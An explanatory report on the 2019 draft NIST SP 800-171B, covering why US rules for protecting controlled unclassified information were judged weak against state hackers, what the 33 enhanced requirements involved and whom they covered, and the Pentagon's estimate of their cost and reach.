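# The draft SP 800-171B dispute and the choice to require top-tier security only from high-value programs

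## Why the existing rules were thought too weak against state hackers, 2015 to early 2019

Draft Special Publication 800-171B is a set of security requirements that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published for comment in June 2019. It was meant to help companies, universities and other organizations outside government protect sensitive but unclassified government information from hackers working for foreign states. The requirements would apply only if the information belonged to a "critical program" or a "high value asset" (roughly, a weapons project or a system whose loss would do the country serious harm) and an agency wrote them into a contract. Contractors and universities still objected to the draft's cost, feasibility and unclear scope. NIST issued the final version as SP 800-172 in February 2021, and the Pentagon later based the top level of its contractor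 certification program on it. The US government chose to ask for top-tier security from a few holders of valuable information instead of a whole sector, and governments now face the same choice with the companies that train the most capable AI models.

### The baseline and the clause that made it binding

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is government information that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires its holders to protect. NIST's examples range from people's names and Social Security numbers to critical defense information. A 2010 executive order set up the CUI program. A National Archives rule of September 2016 then told agencies how to safeguard CUI and made NIST's SP 800-171 the standard for CUI on systems outside government (Hadeka, Scheimer and colleagues, 2019, *NIST set to "enhance" contractor cybersecurity duties*).

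SP 800-171 first appeared in 2015. Its 110 requirements cover matters such as who may log in and how an organization keeps audit records, handles removable media and responds to incidents. Ross, Viscuso and colleagues (2016), in *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations*, derived them from the "moderate" set of controls in NIST's catalog for federal agencies' own computers. Moderate is the level for systems whose compromise would do serious harm; a higher level exists for severe or catastrophic harm. They kept only what bears on confidentiality, and they expected contractors to comply largely by using systems and practices they already had. The same 110 requirements applied to all controlled unclassified information (CUI), so a personnel form and a set of drawings for a submarine weapon got the same protection if both were CUI.

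NIST publications like SP 800-171 do not by themselves bind anyone outside government. A contract clause, 252.204-7012 in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's purchasing rules, made SP 800-171 compulsory for the defense industry. The Pentagon introduced the clause through two interim rules in August and December 2015 and settled it in the final rule, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016). Contractors under the clause must implement SP 800-171 on every unclassified system that handles "covered defense information". The term includes all categories of CUI, whether the Pentagon supplies and marks the information or the contractor produces it during the work. Contractors must also report cyber incidents and pass the same terms to any subcontractor that needs the information, a practice known as flow-down.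 Contracts purely for off-the-shelf goods are exempt, and fundamental research falls outside the clause because, properly scoped, it involves no such information. *DOD Issues Final DFARS Rule on Network Penetration and Cloud Computing*, a client note on the law firm Wiley's site, gives the deadline for full implementation as 31 December 2017.

NIST put the number of businesses bound in this way at over 60,000, and Route Fifty's *NIST issues new cyber guidelines for contractors* put it at about 65,000, counting subcontractors. Many were small, and several of the 25 parties that commented on the interim rules warned that small suppliers could not afford the work. The Department of Defense answered that lost technology would cost the nation much more, and that information does not lose value when it moves from a large contractor to a small one. This is a good argument for a uniform rule, but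 it is slightly inconsistent with the tier the Pentagon asked for three years later.

Checks on contractors' compliance were light. PubKGroup's *Guidance on Securing Controlled Unclassified Information*, a summary written for contractors, describes a system in which most companies certified their own compliance, while program offices, the Inspector General and the Pentagon's contract managers each reviewed some of them.

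### Why the baseline did not reach the advanced persistent threat

Security specialists use the term advanced persistent threat (APT) for a skilled, well-resourced attacker, usually a state, that keeps working on a chosen target for months or years. Persistence matters most, because an ordinary criminal who can't get into one company moves on to another, while a state that wants a particular weapon design has to keep trying the company that holds it. It tries the staff, then a supplier, then a previously unknown software flaw, and one of these eventually works. Measures that make each attempt less likely to succeed therefore only delay a break-in. The harm then depends on whether the victim notices, whether the intruder can move from one machine to the next, and how much data is stolen.

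The draft *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2019) states that the baseline requirements "are not designed to address the APT", or advanced persistent threat. Robert Metzger, a procurement lawyer and co-author of a report on supply-chain security that the research organization MITRE wrote for the Pentagon, had given a fuller explanation the previous autumn. In an interview with Weber (2018), *Procurement lawyer questions adequacy of NIST guides, DOD rules*, he called SP 800-171 a good start that emphasized the network perimeter and the secrecy of data. An APT, he said, may sit inside a system for months or years before doing harm, and may corrupt data or disable the system as well as steal information. He expected any new requirements to include monitoring the traffic that leaves a network, since an implanted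 program normally has to report back to whoever planted it.

Metzger describes the baseline's emphasis fairly, though it does have requirements for audit records, monitoring and incident response. It does not assume that the attacker is already inside. Ron Ross, the NIST computer scientist who led the work on both documents, stated that assumption when the draft came out, saying that the game is only beginning at the first breach.

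### A theft, two surveys and an audit

The clearest example came in January and February 2018. According to The Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*, Chinese government hackers broke into the network of a company working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Newport, Rhode Island, and stole 614 gigabytes of material. The material included signals and sensor data, information about submarine cryptographic systems, the submarine development unit's electronic warfare library, and data on Sea Dragon, a project to fit an existing weapon to an existing Navy platform. The Pentagon had spent or requested more than $300 million for Sea Dragon since late 2015. Unnamed US officials, the newspaper's source, attributed the theft to a branch of China's Ministry of State Security in Guangdong. Neither they nor the Navy identified the company.

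All of this material was stored on an unclassified network, although the officials said that, taken together, it would count as classified. Rules that grade documents one at a time handle such cases badly, because files that are not very sensitive on their own can together reveal a military secret.

However, the theft is weaker evidence against the baseline than it looks. The deadline for implementing SP 800-171 had passed only weeks before, and The Washington Post's report leaves open whether the company had met it. The hackers may have breached a compliant network or one that did not yet meet the requirements.

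On 28 September 2018 James Geurts, the assistant secretary in charge of Navy acquisition, issued a memorandum on contractor networks. Miles & Stockbridge's *DOD Contractor Cybersecurity* describes it as a response to high-profile hacks, applying to contracts that posed enough risk to a critical program or technology. Crowell & Moring's *Navy Makes Waves By Increasing Cybersecurity Requirements* (2018) lists among its demands a fully implemented security plan, open to government evaluation, and immediate compliance with requirements that contractors had found difficult, such as multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). The memorandum gave one military service a narrow upper tier of security about nine months before NIST proposed one for everybody. About a year after the memorandum, Inside Government Contracts reported that the Navy had written these terms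 into its own acquisition rules, again only for critical programs.

Surveys also suggested that compliance with the existing rules was poor. In a 2018 survey of small and mid-sized defense contractors cited by Route Fifty, 45% had not read SP 800-171. Many respondents found the document hard to understand, and some underestimated the cost of compliance by as much as a factor of ten. A small-business task force of the National Defense Industrial Association also surveyed 285 contractors. These respondents came through a trade association, so they were probably better informed than the average supplier. Even so, *NIST 800-171/DFARS 252-204.7012 Compliance and the DoD's Small Business Base* (Newborn, Shaw and colleagues, September 2019) reported widespread confusion among them about what counted as CUI. It suggested that a significant part of the industry might still be unaware that the rules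 applied to it, and warned that the cost of compliance could put firms of one to five people out of business.

The most detailed examination of contractors' networks is the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), which the Secretary of Defense had requested. It came out on 23 July 2019, a month after NIST published the draft, so its findings confirmed an existing worry but did not prompt the draft. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with defense contracts worth $1 million or more. Seventeen dropped out because their contracts had expired, involved no CUI, or kept the CUI on government equipment. That left nine, plus a tenth that the auditors revisited from an earlier review of missile defense contractors. The sample was not statistical, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate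 for the industry.

The auditors found basic security failures at the nine contractors, including in multifactor authentication, strong passwords, finding and fixing known vulnerabilities, protecting CUI on removable media, locking accounts after failed logins, and limiting access to what a user's job required. Government contracting offices also failed to verify security before awarding contracts, did not reliably mark CUI, and did not always know which contracts involved it, so the Pentagon did not know how much of its information contractors held. The auditors also reported that 126 contractors had notified the Pentagon of 248 security incidents between March 2015 and June 2018. That total includes stolen laptops and accidental disclosures as well as intrusions, so it does not show how many state attacks occurred.

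If companies have not switched on multifactor authentication, the obvious remedy is to enforce the 110 requirements they have already accepted. The Pentagon was already moving that way. According to Hunton's *NIST Issues Draft Cybersecurity Guidelines for Federal Contractors* (2019), it had been flexible about verification until a memorandum of 21 January 2019 ordered closer review. Neither the surveys nor the audit tested whether a contractor that met all 110 would have kept out state hackers. The case for additional requirements therefore rests on the argument that the baseline was not designed for an intruder who gets in and stays, and on a run of thefts from unclassified networks. Ross told Route Fifty that attacks over the previous 18 months had given China and other nations a windfall of military secrets and had forced defense officials to re-examine the rules.

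### From an appendix to a separate supplement

NIST announced its response in stages, beginning with a day-long public meeting on 18 October 2018 at its Maryland headquarters with the Defense Department and the National Archives. The notice, NIST's *CUI Security Requirements Workshop* (2018), described the meeting as an overview of the existing rules, but Ross said there that more was coming. Weber (2018), in *NIST official*, reported the next day that NIST would issue a draft second revision of SP 800-171 before the end of the year, with an appendix of enhanced requirements for "very critical information" that adversaries were targeting. PubKGroup's account puts the revision's release in March 2019 and calls the new requirements "optional", meaning that agencies could make them mandatory where appropriate and other contractors could adopt them by choice.

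Weber reported that contractors would determine whether they held very critical information, while PubKGroup reported that agencies could impose the requirements. The 2019 draft left the decision to agencies. Officials at the workshop rejected suggestions that outside assessors check compliance with the baseline because they feared a "cottage industry" of inconsistent inspectors, but they said the government was considering outside assessments for very high-risk situations.

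No revision appeared by March. In the spring of 2019, after the Pentagon asked for additional guidance, NIST and its co-authors wrote the enhanced requirements as a separate supplement, SP 800-171B, and made only minor editorial changes to SP 800-171 itself. NIST did not explain the move out of the appendix in its June notices, but the way the rules worked suggests a reason. By late 2018, NIST officials said, more than a million federal contracts contained the SP 800-171 requirements. Anything added to those requirements would have reached every contractor bound by them, including machine shops that had not read the first version, whereas a separate document would apply only to contracts in which an agency named it.

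Cost was another reason not to raise the baseline for everyone. Ross conceded to Route Fifty that the new protections could be "a heavy lift" financially, and he expected agencies to impose them on only a small percentage of programs and assets. A higher baseline would also have broken the original promise that contractors could mostly use what they had.

Pentagon officials also disagreed about whether the CUI rule legally allowed agencies to require more than SP 800-171. When the Inspector General recommended that the Pentagon require 15-character passwords from contractors, its chief information office replied that the rule prohibited such additions. The Inspector General read the rule as allowing stricter terms when warranted. If the information office was right, an agency that wanted more than SP 800-171 needed a recognized document to cite, and a second NIST publication would meet that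 need.

The weak point of a separate tier is applying it to the right contracts. The government has to know which contracts involve the critical information, and the audit found that some contracting offices could not always say which involved any CUI. Large contractors also tend to pass security clauses down to suppliers by default, as Hadeka and colleagues pointed out, so a narrow rule can spread well beyond the companies it was written for.

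### Industry's early case for concentration

Before draft SP 800-171B existed, defense industry representatives were asking the government to focus its efforts where they mattered most. On 26 March 2019, John Luddy testified before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee (Luddy 2019). He was vice president for national security policy at the Aerospace Industries Association, which represented nearly 340 manufacturers and suppliers. The National Security Archive at George Washington University also holds a copy of his statement.

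Luddy complained that the 2015 clause had stretched the protected category to nearly everything a major contractor uses to do defense work. The CUI registry had over 100 categories, and the guide to marking them ran to 41 pages, so officials tended to over-protect mundane material. He asked for a narrower definition so that limited resources could go to the most sensitive information, and warned that if industry had to protect everything then in the category, "we will protect nothing." He also called the Pentagon's use of SP 800-171 a static solution to a dynamic problem, and doubted that small and mid-sized suppliers could manage the risk from advanced adversaries on their own.

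He spoke for the companies that would pay, so he had a clear interest in a shorter list. His argument is still sound on its own terms, and the task force of Newborn and colleagues, which included smaller firms, made a related recommendation. It proposed extending the Navy's approach to the whole Defense Department, while admitting that this would mean more work for program offices.

But Luddy wanted the government to protect less information and spend the savings on the most important of it, whereas NIST's draft added a top layer of requirements and kept all the existing ones. He had also objected to individual services adding their own requirements without consulting industry on feasibility and cost, and had asked that any new requirements go through the customary regulatory process, with comments from the affected companies.

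## What the June 2019 draft required and whom it covered

NIST published draft SP 800-171B for comment on 19 June 2019, under a title that ends "Enhanced Security Requirements for Critical Programs and High Value Assets". NIST's *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019), the accompanying notice, set the same limit, so the scope was already narrow before any contractor or university had commented. NIST wrote far less about how to identify the programs and assets that qualified.

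### A defense that allows for a break-in

*Guerrillas Of The NIST* (The Government Contractor, 2019) lists the three parts of the draft's strategy in NIST's terms. "Penetration resistant architecture" means building a network that offers an intruder few ways in and few places to stay. "Damage limiting operations" means the day-to-day work of detecting intruders and limiting what they can reach. "Designing for cyber resiliency and survivability" means building systems that keep working during an attack or recover quickly afterwards. NIST drew most of the requirements from two documents it had not yet finished, a guide to engineering systems that withstand attack (SP 800-160, Volume 2) and the fifth revision of its catalog of controls for federal agencies (SP 800-53).

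Ross's assumption that attackers may get in also appears in the draft. NIST wrote that the APT "may find ways to breach those primary boundary defenses" and run malicious code inside (quoted in Acalvio 2019, a paper promoting the company's deception software). Acalvio went further and told readers to assume that attackers will get in. NIST wrote only that they may, but several of the draft's most demanding requirements, such as deceiving intruders and hunting for them, are of little use unless somebody is already inside.

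Under the enhanced requirements, a company can suffer a break-in and still have done its job if it finds the intruder early and little information leaves the network. Compliance is also harder to inspect. An inspector can check fairly quickly whether a company has switched on multifactor authentication, but needs judgment to decide whether a team of analysts would find a patient intruder.

### How many requirements there were

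The draft contained 33 requirements, though published counts differ. Hunton counted 31, NIST's news release and Acalvio gave 32, and The Government Contractor gave 33. ND-ISAC (2019), a cybersecurity group of about 100 defense companies, went through the draft line by line in its comments to NIST and referred to its "33 controls". Scott Goodwin, an IT auditor, reproduced the wording of each requirement in an overview for the security company Tripwire, and his list has 33 entries.

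The draft's 33 requirements fall into 10 of the baseline's 14 families. Risk assessment has seven, system and information integrity six, and system and communications protection four. Access control, configuration management, and identification and authentication have three each, while training, incident response, and personnel security have two each. Security assessment has one, an annual penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. A system within the draft's scope would also have to meet the full baseline, for a total of 143 requirements.

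### What the most demanding requirements involve

Two of the access requirements limit what an attacker can do with one stolen password or one infected home computer. NIST called for "dual authorization" of critical or sensitive operations, meaning that two people must approve a command before the system carries it out. A table in the draft, which ND-ISAC reprinted, links this requirement to changing systems, protecting audit records, handling backups and wiping storage media. An intruder who had taken over one administrator's account could not erase the record of the break-in without deceiving a second person or taking over that person's account. The organization has to decide which operations count as critical, install software that holds a command until the second person approves it, and keep somebody available to approve urgent repairs at night. Two-person approval does much less against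 ordinary data theft, because engineers do not usually need a colleague's permission to open the drawings they work on.

The draft also required organizations to allow access only from devices they own, provide or issue. Employees could not open protected files on a personal phone, and a visiting engineer could not plug in a laptop from another company. An organization can patch and inspect only the machines it controls, so a private machine is an easy way in for attackers. The requirement would change little for a company that already issues every employee a laptop, but a university laboratory where students work on their own computers would have to buy and manage machines for the project.

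Requirement 3.13.4e is a single line that requires organizations to use physical and logical isolation in the design of their systems. Physical isolation means separate equipment, such as a server that shares no cables with the office network. Logical isolation means separation by software, such as dividing one set of cables and switches into virtual networks that cannot reach each other. Read literally, the "and" in the 2019 wording requires some of each. A later ND-ISAC guide to the requirement covers both forms of network segmentation.

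Isolation works only if the organization controls what crosses the boundary, so another requirement called for secure transfer between networks with different levels of protection. NIST linked it to controls that check a file's type, labels and content before letting it through. An intruder trying to copy 614 gigabytes, the amount stolen from the Navy's contractor in 2018, would have to send the data through such a checkpoint or find a way around it. Isolation is probably the most valuable requirement in the draft, because it limits both what an intruder can reach and how much of the company the other requirements have to cover. It also burdens staff, who have to move ordinary work in and out of the protected area.

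The draft also required a full-time security operations center (SOC), a staffed unit that watches the organization's networks and responds to attacks. ND-ISAC read "full-time" as 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Keeping one analyst on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sickness, and keeping two on duty takes more than eight. A company of 30 people cannot do that alone, but the draft indicated that organizations could hire outside firms to provide the SOC. A separate requirement called for a response team that could reach any location the organization named within 24 hours.

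A SOC mostly reacts to alarms, which a careful intruder tries not to set off. The draft therefore also required threat hunting, in which analysts search for intruders without waiting for an alarm. A hunter might suppose that somebody is using an administrator's stolen account, list every login by that account over several months, and look for ones at odd hours or from unfamiliar machines. Hunters also look for "indicators of compromise", traces such as a file that other victims have found or a connection to a server that a known hacking group uses. To support this, other requirements had organizations collect threat intelligence and use indicators from outside sources. Hunting takes experienced people and records that go back far enough, so it is hard for a small firm to start from nothing.

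Deception was the strangest requirement for most companies. NIST wanted organizations to confuse and mislead intruders through some mix of misdirection, tainting or disinformation. A company might set up a server that appears to hold weapon designs but contains nothing real. Employees have no reason to open it, so any attempt to open it strongly suggests an intruder. The company might also plant false drawings to waste a rival's time, or mark files so that it can recognize them if they turn up elsewhere. It then has to keep the false material convincing and make sure its own engineers never build from it.

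NIST also wanted diverse components, so that one piece of malicious code could not spread through every machine. If a company runs its file servers on one operating system and its backups on another, a flaw in the first does not expose both. But two products have more flaws between them than one, and staff must know how to maintain both. Using a second system to protect the backups helps more than randomly mixing systems across desktop computers. A related requirement called for making systems harder to map through unpredictability, a "moving target defense" (such as changing network addresses), or "non-persistence" (such as temporary desktops destroyed after each session).

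Finally, the draft required organizations to refresh their systems from a known, trusted state at least twice a year. In practice this means wiping a machine and reinstalling its software from a clean copy, which removes most programs that an intruder has hidden there. If refreshes come every six months and an intruder is equally likely to arrive on any day, a hidden program lasts three months on average and six at most. This helps against attackers who would otherwise stay for years. However, an intruder who still has a working password can come back, and some malicious code lives in the hardware's built-in software, which a normal reinstallation does not replace. Because the clean copy also needs protection, another requirement called for a trusted repository of approved components.

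Many of the remaining requirements were closer to ordinary good practice, such as practical exercises in security training, a complete inventory of equipment, and a plan for risks from suppliers. To leave less for thieves to steal, organizations also had to review their storage periodically and delete CUI they no longer needed, as far as federal record-keeping rules allowed. This was one of the most useful requirements and one of the least expensive.

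Goodwin described the new requirements as generally more prescriptive than the baseline. This is true of those with numbers, such as the 24-hour response and the twice-yearly refresh, but others set no threshold. The draft does not specify how many kinds of component make a network diverse, or which operations are "critical or sensitive". ND-ISAC also found that the glossary had no entries for security operations center, threat hunting or deception, or for two of the strategy's headings, penetration resistant architecture and damage limiting operations.

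### The chain of conditions

An organization had to follow the enhanced requirements only if all of these conditions held:

- The organization's system holds, processes or transmits CUI.
- That CUI belongs to a critical program or a high value asset.
- The particular component handles that CUI, or provides security protection for a component that does.
- A federal agency has made the requirements mandatory in a contract, grant or other agreement.

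NIST repeated the contract condition, with emphasis, in a text box before the first chapter. In the July 2020 text of the rule, NIST changed "contained in" a critical program to "associated with" one. That text also excludes systems that an organization runs on an agency's behalf and categories of CUI for which a law or government-wide policy already prescribes specific safeguards.

The rule applies to certain components rather than whole companies, but it covers a little more than it first seems to. A firewall that never stores a drawing is still covered if it protects the server that does. So is the server that checks passwords, and probably the tools that the SOC uses to watch the network.

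The enhanced requirements applied to designated programs and assets that contained CUI, not to any particular category of CUI, according to a sentence in the draft's notes to reviewers that ND-ISAC asked NIST to clarify. Two technical drawings in the same category could therefore need different protection if one was for a new submarine and the other for a truck. Because the government's CUI registry sorts information by category, a contractor could not use it to find out whether the enhanced requirements applied.

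The idea of two levels predates the draft. According to The Government Contractor, the Pentagon proposed in June 2011 one contract clause for "basic" safeguarding of unclassified defense information and another for "enhanced" safeguarding, but later dropped the enhanced level. That proposal would have put both levels into the purchasing rules, whereas NIST's 2019 draft only described what an upper level would contain.

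### One designated contract among ten

Suppose a company of 200 people makes pumps and has ten defense contracts, all involving CUI. The Navy decides that one contract, for a pump on a new submarine, belongs to a critical program, and writes the enhanced requirements into it. Twelve employees work on that contract. The other nine contracts are for ordinary pumps and carry only the 110 baseline requirements.

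How much of the company has to change depends on how it has arranged its network.

| Part of the network | All ten contracts share one network | The submarine contract has its own network |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops of the 12 people on the submarine pump | Covered | Covered |
| File server | Covered, including the files of the other nine contracts | Only the separate server for the submarine pump is covered |
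| Login server and firewall | Covered, because they protect the submarine files | Only those protecting the separate network are covered |
| Laptops of the other 188 people | Not covered, unless they handle or protect the submarine files | Not covered |

On the shared network, one contract in ten brings nearly all of the central equipment under the enhanced requirements. The company has to rebuild its main file server twice a year, although only one of the ten contracts that use it requires this. If the company moves the submarine work to a separate network, the requirements cover only a dozen laptops and a few servers, and the other work continues as before. But if the separate network still relies on the company's main login server, that server is covered too. Companies therefore have an incentive to separate their sensitive work, which the isolation requirement also called for.

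The company would not have to meet the requirements if any of these conditions failed. If the submarine program buys a standard pump from the catalog and no CUI is exchanged, there is nothing for the requirements to protect. If the Navy regards the program as critical but leaves the requirements out of the contract, the company has no duty to meet them, even if a foreign state wants the design. NIST did invite organizations to adopt the requirements voluntarily, including critical infrastructure operators with no government contract.

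The case is harder if an over-cautious contracting officer puts the requirements into one of the nine ordinary contracts. The company could argue from NIST's scope rule that the requirements should not apply, because an ordinary truck pump is not part of a critical program. But to win, it would have to show what a critical program is, which it could not do from the draft.

### One term with a definition and one without

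The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run, had already defined a high value asset (HVA) in its memorandum M-19-03 of December 2018. An agency may designate federal information or a federal information system as an HVA if it is of high value to the government or its adversaries, if the agency cannot carry out its primary essential functions on time without it, or if it serves a critical function in keeping the federal civilian agencies secure as a whole.

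The criterion that matters most for a defense contractor, value to the government or its adversaries, is very broad. Nearly any unpublished fact about a weapon has some value to an adversary, so the agency's designation decisions limit the category more than the definition does. The memorandum also concerned federal information and federal systems. A contractor's own network is normally neither, and would count as an HVA only because of the government information stored on it.

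Ross used the term more loosely in the NIST news release on the day the draft came out. "Everyone has high value assets, from small businesses to Fortune 500 companies," he said, encouraging voluntary use of the requirements. That was true in the everyday sense of the term, but the memorandum gave it a very different meaning, and the draft's glossary had no entry showing which one NIST intended.

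"Critical program" was even less clear. The glossary omitted it too, and ND-ISAC repeatedly noted in its comments that the term was undefined. A new missile submarine is clearly critical and a contract to mow the lawns at a base is not, but the draft gave no criteria for deciding harder cases, such as early research that might lead to a weapon, a bearing used in forty kinds of vehicle, or repairs to an old fighter that still flies. A contractor also needed to know which official would decide, whether it would hear of the decision before bidding, and how long a designation would last.

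NIST had good reason to let agencies choose which programs qualified, because it wrote for the whole government. The Pentagon knows its weapons better than a standards agency does, and a definition that suited the Navy might not have suited NASA. This arrangement works if each agency then publishes its own criteria. But in the summer of 2019, companies had to comment on a draft that did not contain the criteria for which programs it covered. The next draft, issued a year later, still gave no guidance on which programs or assets qualified, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra (2020).

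## The Pentagon's 2019 estimate of cost and reach

Alongside the June 2019 draft, the Department of Defense published an analysis for companies that estimated the cost of the enhanced requirements. The department predicted that very few companies would have to meet them and that the government would usually reimburse those that did. It took comments on the analysis through its own docket, DOD-2019-OS-0072, while comments on the draft went to NIST.

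### Eighty companies out of 69,000

According to one law firm's account of the analysis, the Pentagon counted 69,000 contractors that held CUI and expected 80 of them to come under the enhanced requirements, at a total cost of $66 million. It sorted the 80 by number of endpoints (laptops, servers and other devices on a network). The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

| Endpoints per company | Companies | Endpoints in the group |
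|---|---|---|
| 25 to 50 | 50 | 1,250 to 2,500 |
| 50 to 100 | 10 | 500 to 1,000 |
| 750 to 1,500 | 20 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| All sizes | 80 | 16,750 to 33,500 |

Dividing $66 million by 80 gives an average of $825,000 per company, or between about $2,000 and $4,000 per endpoint. A joint letter from five higher education associations, COGR's *Response to NIST Request for Public Comment on SP 800-171B* (2019), describes the estimates as ranging "up to" $66 million, so $825,000 may be the top of a range. (COGR is the Council on Governmental Relations, which represents research universities.)

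Few of the 80 companies would probably have paid close to the average. The 20 largest have about 90% of the endpoints. If costs rose in strict proportion to endpoints, each of those 20 would pay about $3 million, each of the ten in the middle about $200,000, and each of the 50 smallest about $100,000. In practice, small companies would pay more than their proportional share, because some expenses, such as a penetration test, don't shrink much with network size. Crowell's *Double Whammy* (2019), a client alert, reported that costs could exceed $1 million but left unclear whether this meant each company. Neither Crowell nor COGR said how many years the estimate covered, which matters a great deal for recurring expenses such as a SOC.

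Law firms also disagreed about the share of contractors affected. Eighty out of 69,000 is about 0.12%. Crowell reported less than 1%, another firm gave 0.5%, and the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts quoted the Pentagon as expecting to affect "less than [0.05%]" of its contractor base. The firm added the brackets, which normally mark a change to the quoted text. Less than 0.05% of 69,000 would be at most 34 companies, fewer than half of the 80. That percentage could be right only if the Pentagon had measured against more than 160,000 companies, but the blog describes the base as contractors that currently process the department's CUI. "Less than 0.5%" would fit the count of 80, so 0.05% is probably a misplaced decimal point. The law firms' summaries do not settle which percentage the Pentagon printed, and the count of 80 is a better guide than any of the percentages.

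The 69,000 figure is also uncertain because contracting offices did not always know which of their contracts involved CUI. Even if the true number were half as large, the share would still be under a quarter of one percent.

The estimate of 80 companies is much more important and harder to check. Someone in the Pentagon must have had a list of critical programs, or at least a rough rule for picking them, to arrive at 50 small, ten medium and 20 large companies. The department did not share the rule with the companies trying to work out whether they were included. COGR drew the same inference, writing that the Pentagon "apparently has a particular subset of defense contractors in mind". NIST's materials did not limit the requirements to that subset.

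The endpoint figures are also ambiguous. If they describe whole companies, the Pentagon expected most of the affected contractors to have a few dozen computers, and none to have more than 1,500. That would leave out the largest weapons makers, which own far more computers and hold much of the information that foreign states want. More plausibly, the Pentagon counted only the machines in the protected part of each company's network. COGR considered this reading but could not tell from the available information whether the costs would apply to isolated enclaves or to an institution's entire network.

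### Why isolation cost the most

According to Inside Government Contracts, the Pentagon named isolation (requirement 3.13.4e) as the "primary factor" in the cost of implementation. The Pentagon took the requirement to mean that a company would separate the computers it uses to develop a critical program's technology from those it uses for other CUI or for commercial products.

This means buying part of the company's network a second time. The protected side needs its own servers, storage and backups, and usually its own login system. An engineer who works on both sides needs two computers, or one that can switch safely between them. The company may need extra licenses for expensive design software, and has to decide what to do with test equipment that both sides share. It then has to move the program's existing files across and find stray copies in people's email. Much of the cost comes at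 the start, and it grows with the number of people on the program.

Isolation also makes the other requirements cheaper to meet. Suppose 1,000 machines in a company can open a critical program's files, but only 50 people need them. Reinstalling the software on all 1,000 machines twice a year, as the draft required, would take 4,000 hours of technicians' time, assuming two hours per reinstallation. If the company moved the files to a separate network with 50 machines, the work would take 200 hours. Removing isolation from the draft would therefore have saved less than the Pentagon's breakdown suggests, because companies would have had to apply the remaining requirements to more machines.

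The SOC estimate is harder to reconstruct. In *The New Math*, a post on the online forum of the professional body ISC2, a pseudonymous security specialist called AppDefects wrote that the Pentagon had put the cost of isolating networks above the long-term cost of running a SOC, and told readers to "go figure that one out". The post is thin evidence and includes no dollar figures.

If AppDefects read the analysis correctly, the Pentagon probably did not expect small companies to staff a SOC themselves. At an assumed $100,000 each in pay and benefits, the 4.2 people needed to keep one analyst on duty around the clock would cost $420,000 a year. For the 50 smallest companies, that would be $21 million a year, which would use up the $66 million in a little over three years. The low figure makes sense if most companies hired an outside firm, which the draft permitted and which shares its analysts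 among many customers, or if the larger companies already had a SOC.

Commenters mostly priced the SOC as though each company would have to build one. Johnson (2019), in *Making sense of DOD's cyber requirements*, reported that they called the requirement unrealistic and too expensive for small and midsize contractors. ND-ISAC thought it might favor companies that already had a SOC. It also pointed out that a company might move its limited SOC staff to the covered network, leaving its other systems less protected. Because this involves no extra spending, the harm to the company would not appear in an estimate like the Pentagon's.

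### What "allowable" means

The Pentagon described the expense as "typically being an allowable contract cost to the government". An allowable cost is one that a contractor may charge to a government contract. It must be reasonable and related to the work, and neither the contract nor federal purchasing rules may exclude it.

How much this helps a company depends on the type of contract. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs and usually adds a fee. The Pentagon often uses these contracts to develop new weapons because the costs are too uncertain to set a price in advance. Under a fixed-price contract, the government normally pays the agreed price whatever the company spends, so a company that underestimated its security costs has to cover the difference.

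A company with both types of contract may be reimbursed for only part of what it spends. Suppose it spends $825,000 and does 60% of its business under cost-reimbursement contracts. If the money buys a separate network for one of those contracts, the company can charge the full amount to that contract. If it buys something that serves the whole company, as a SOC usually does, the company spreads the cost over all its work. The government then reimburses $495,000, and the company has to recover the other $330,000 through the prices of its remaining work.

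Inside Government Contracts objected that the Pentagon's assurance did not account for companies that sell commercial items and are not paid on a cost-reimbursement basis. These companies would have to recover the expense in their prices. The objection is fair, but it has less force when a company knows about the requirements before it bids. Every bidder then faces them and can raise its price, so the government still pays, although a competitor that already has a SOC can bid lower. A company is worse off if the agency wants to add the requirements after the price is agreed. A commercial supplier can usually refuse such a change or ask for more money, but a small one may not want to argue with its main customer.

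The Pentagon's assurance does not help a company that invests and then loses the competition. Inside Government Contracts advised contractors to start considering whether they could comply, because implementation might take time and additional resources. COGR said that universities could not adopt the controls in the time most contract negotiations take. A bidder that has to be ready on the day of the award must therefore spend the money beforehand. If three companies each build an $825,000 environment to compete for one contract, they spend $2.475 million in total, and the two losers have no contract to which they can charge their $1.65 million. Three bidders for each of the 80 places would raise the total from $66 million to $198 million.

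That is close to a worst case. Some losing bidders would bid for another critical program later, or already hold one. An agency could also let the winner build the protected network after the award, so that only one company spends the money, but then the work would start late or the sensitive files would stay on the old network until the new one was ready. The draft left that choice to agencies, and the program's cost depends heavily on it.

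### Whether $66 million was too low

CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association, wrote that "NIST should reconsider its assessment of the costs of compliance" and that these costs would "likely be substantial", Inside Defense reported. The assessment was the Pentagon's, and comments on it belonged in the Pentagon's docket. CTIA gave no figure in the passage Inside Defense quoted.

CTIA's claim is compatible with the Pentagon's numbers. The $66 million total is small for a department that had spent or requested more than $300 million on the Sea Dragon project alone, but it is low because the Pentagon multiplied a large cost per company by a small number of companies. A bill of $825,000 is a lot for a firm with 40 computers. Isolation would be especially expensive for companies that use the same engineers and networks for defense and commercial work. The Pentagon therefore had a good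 answer to fears that the requirements would ruin the defense industry as a whole, but a much weaker one for a small company that had to pay for them.

If each of the 20 largest companies passed the requirements down to ten suppliers that the Pentagon had not counted, the number of affected companies would rise from 80 to 280, and the total cost, at the same average per company, would be $231 million. Those 280 companies would still be only 0.4% of the 69,000. Inside Government Contracts called it conceivable that the Pentagon would eventually impose the requirements on more contractors than it projected. The estimate covered only the Pentagon's contractors, although any federal agency could put the requirements into a contract or a grant.

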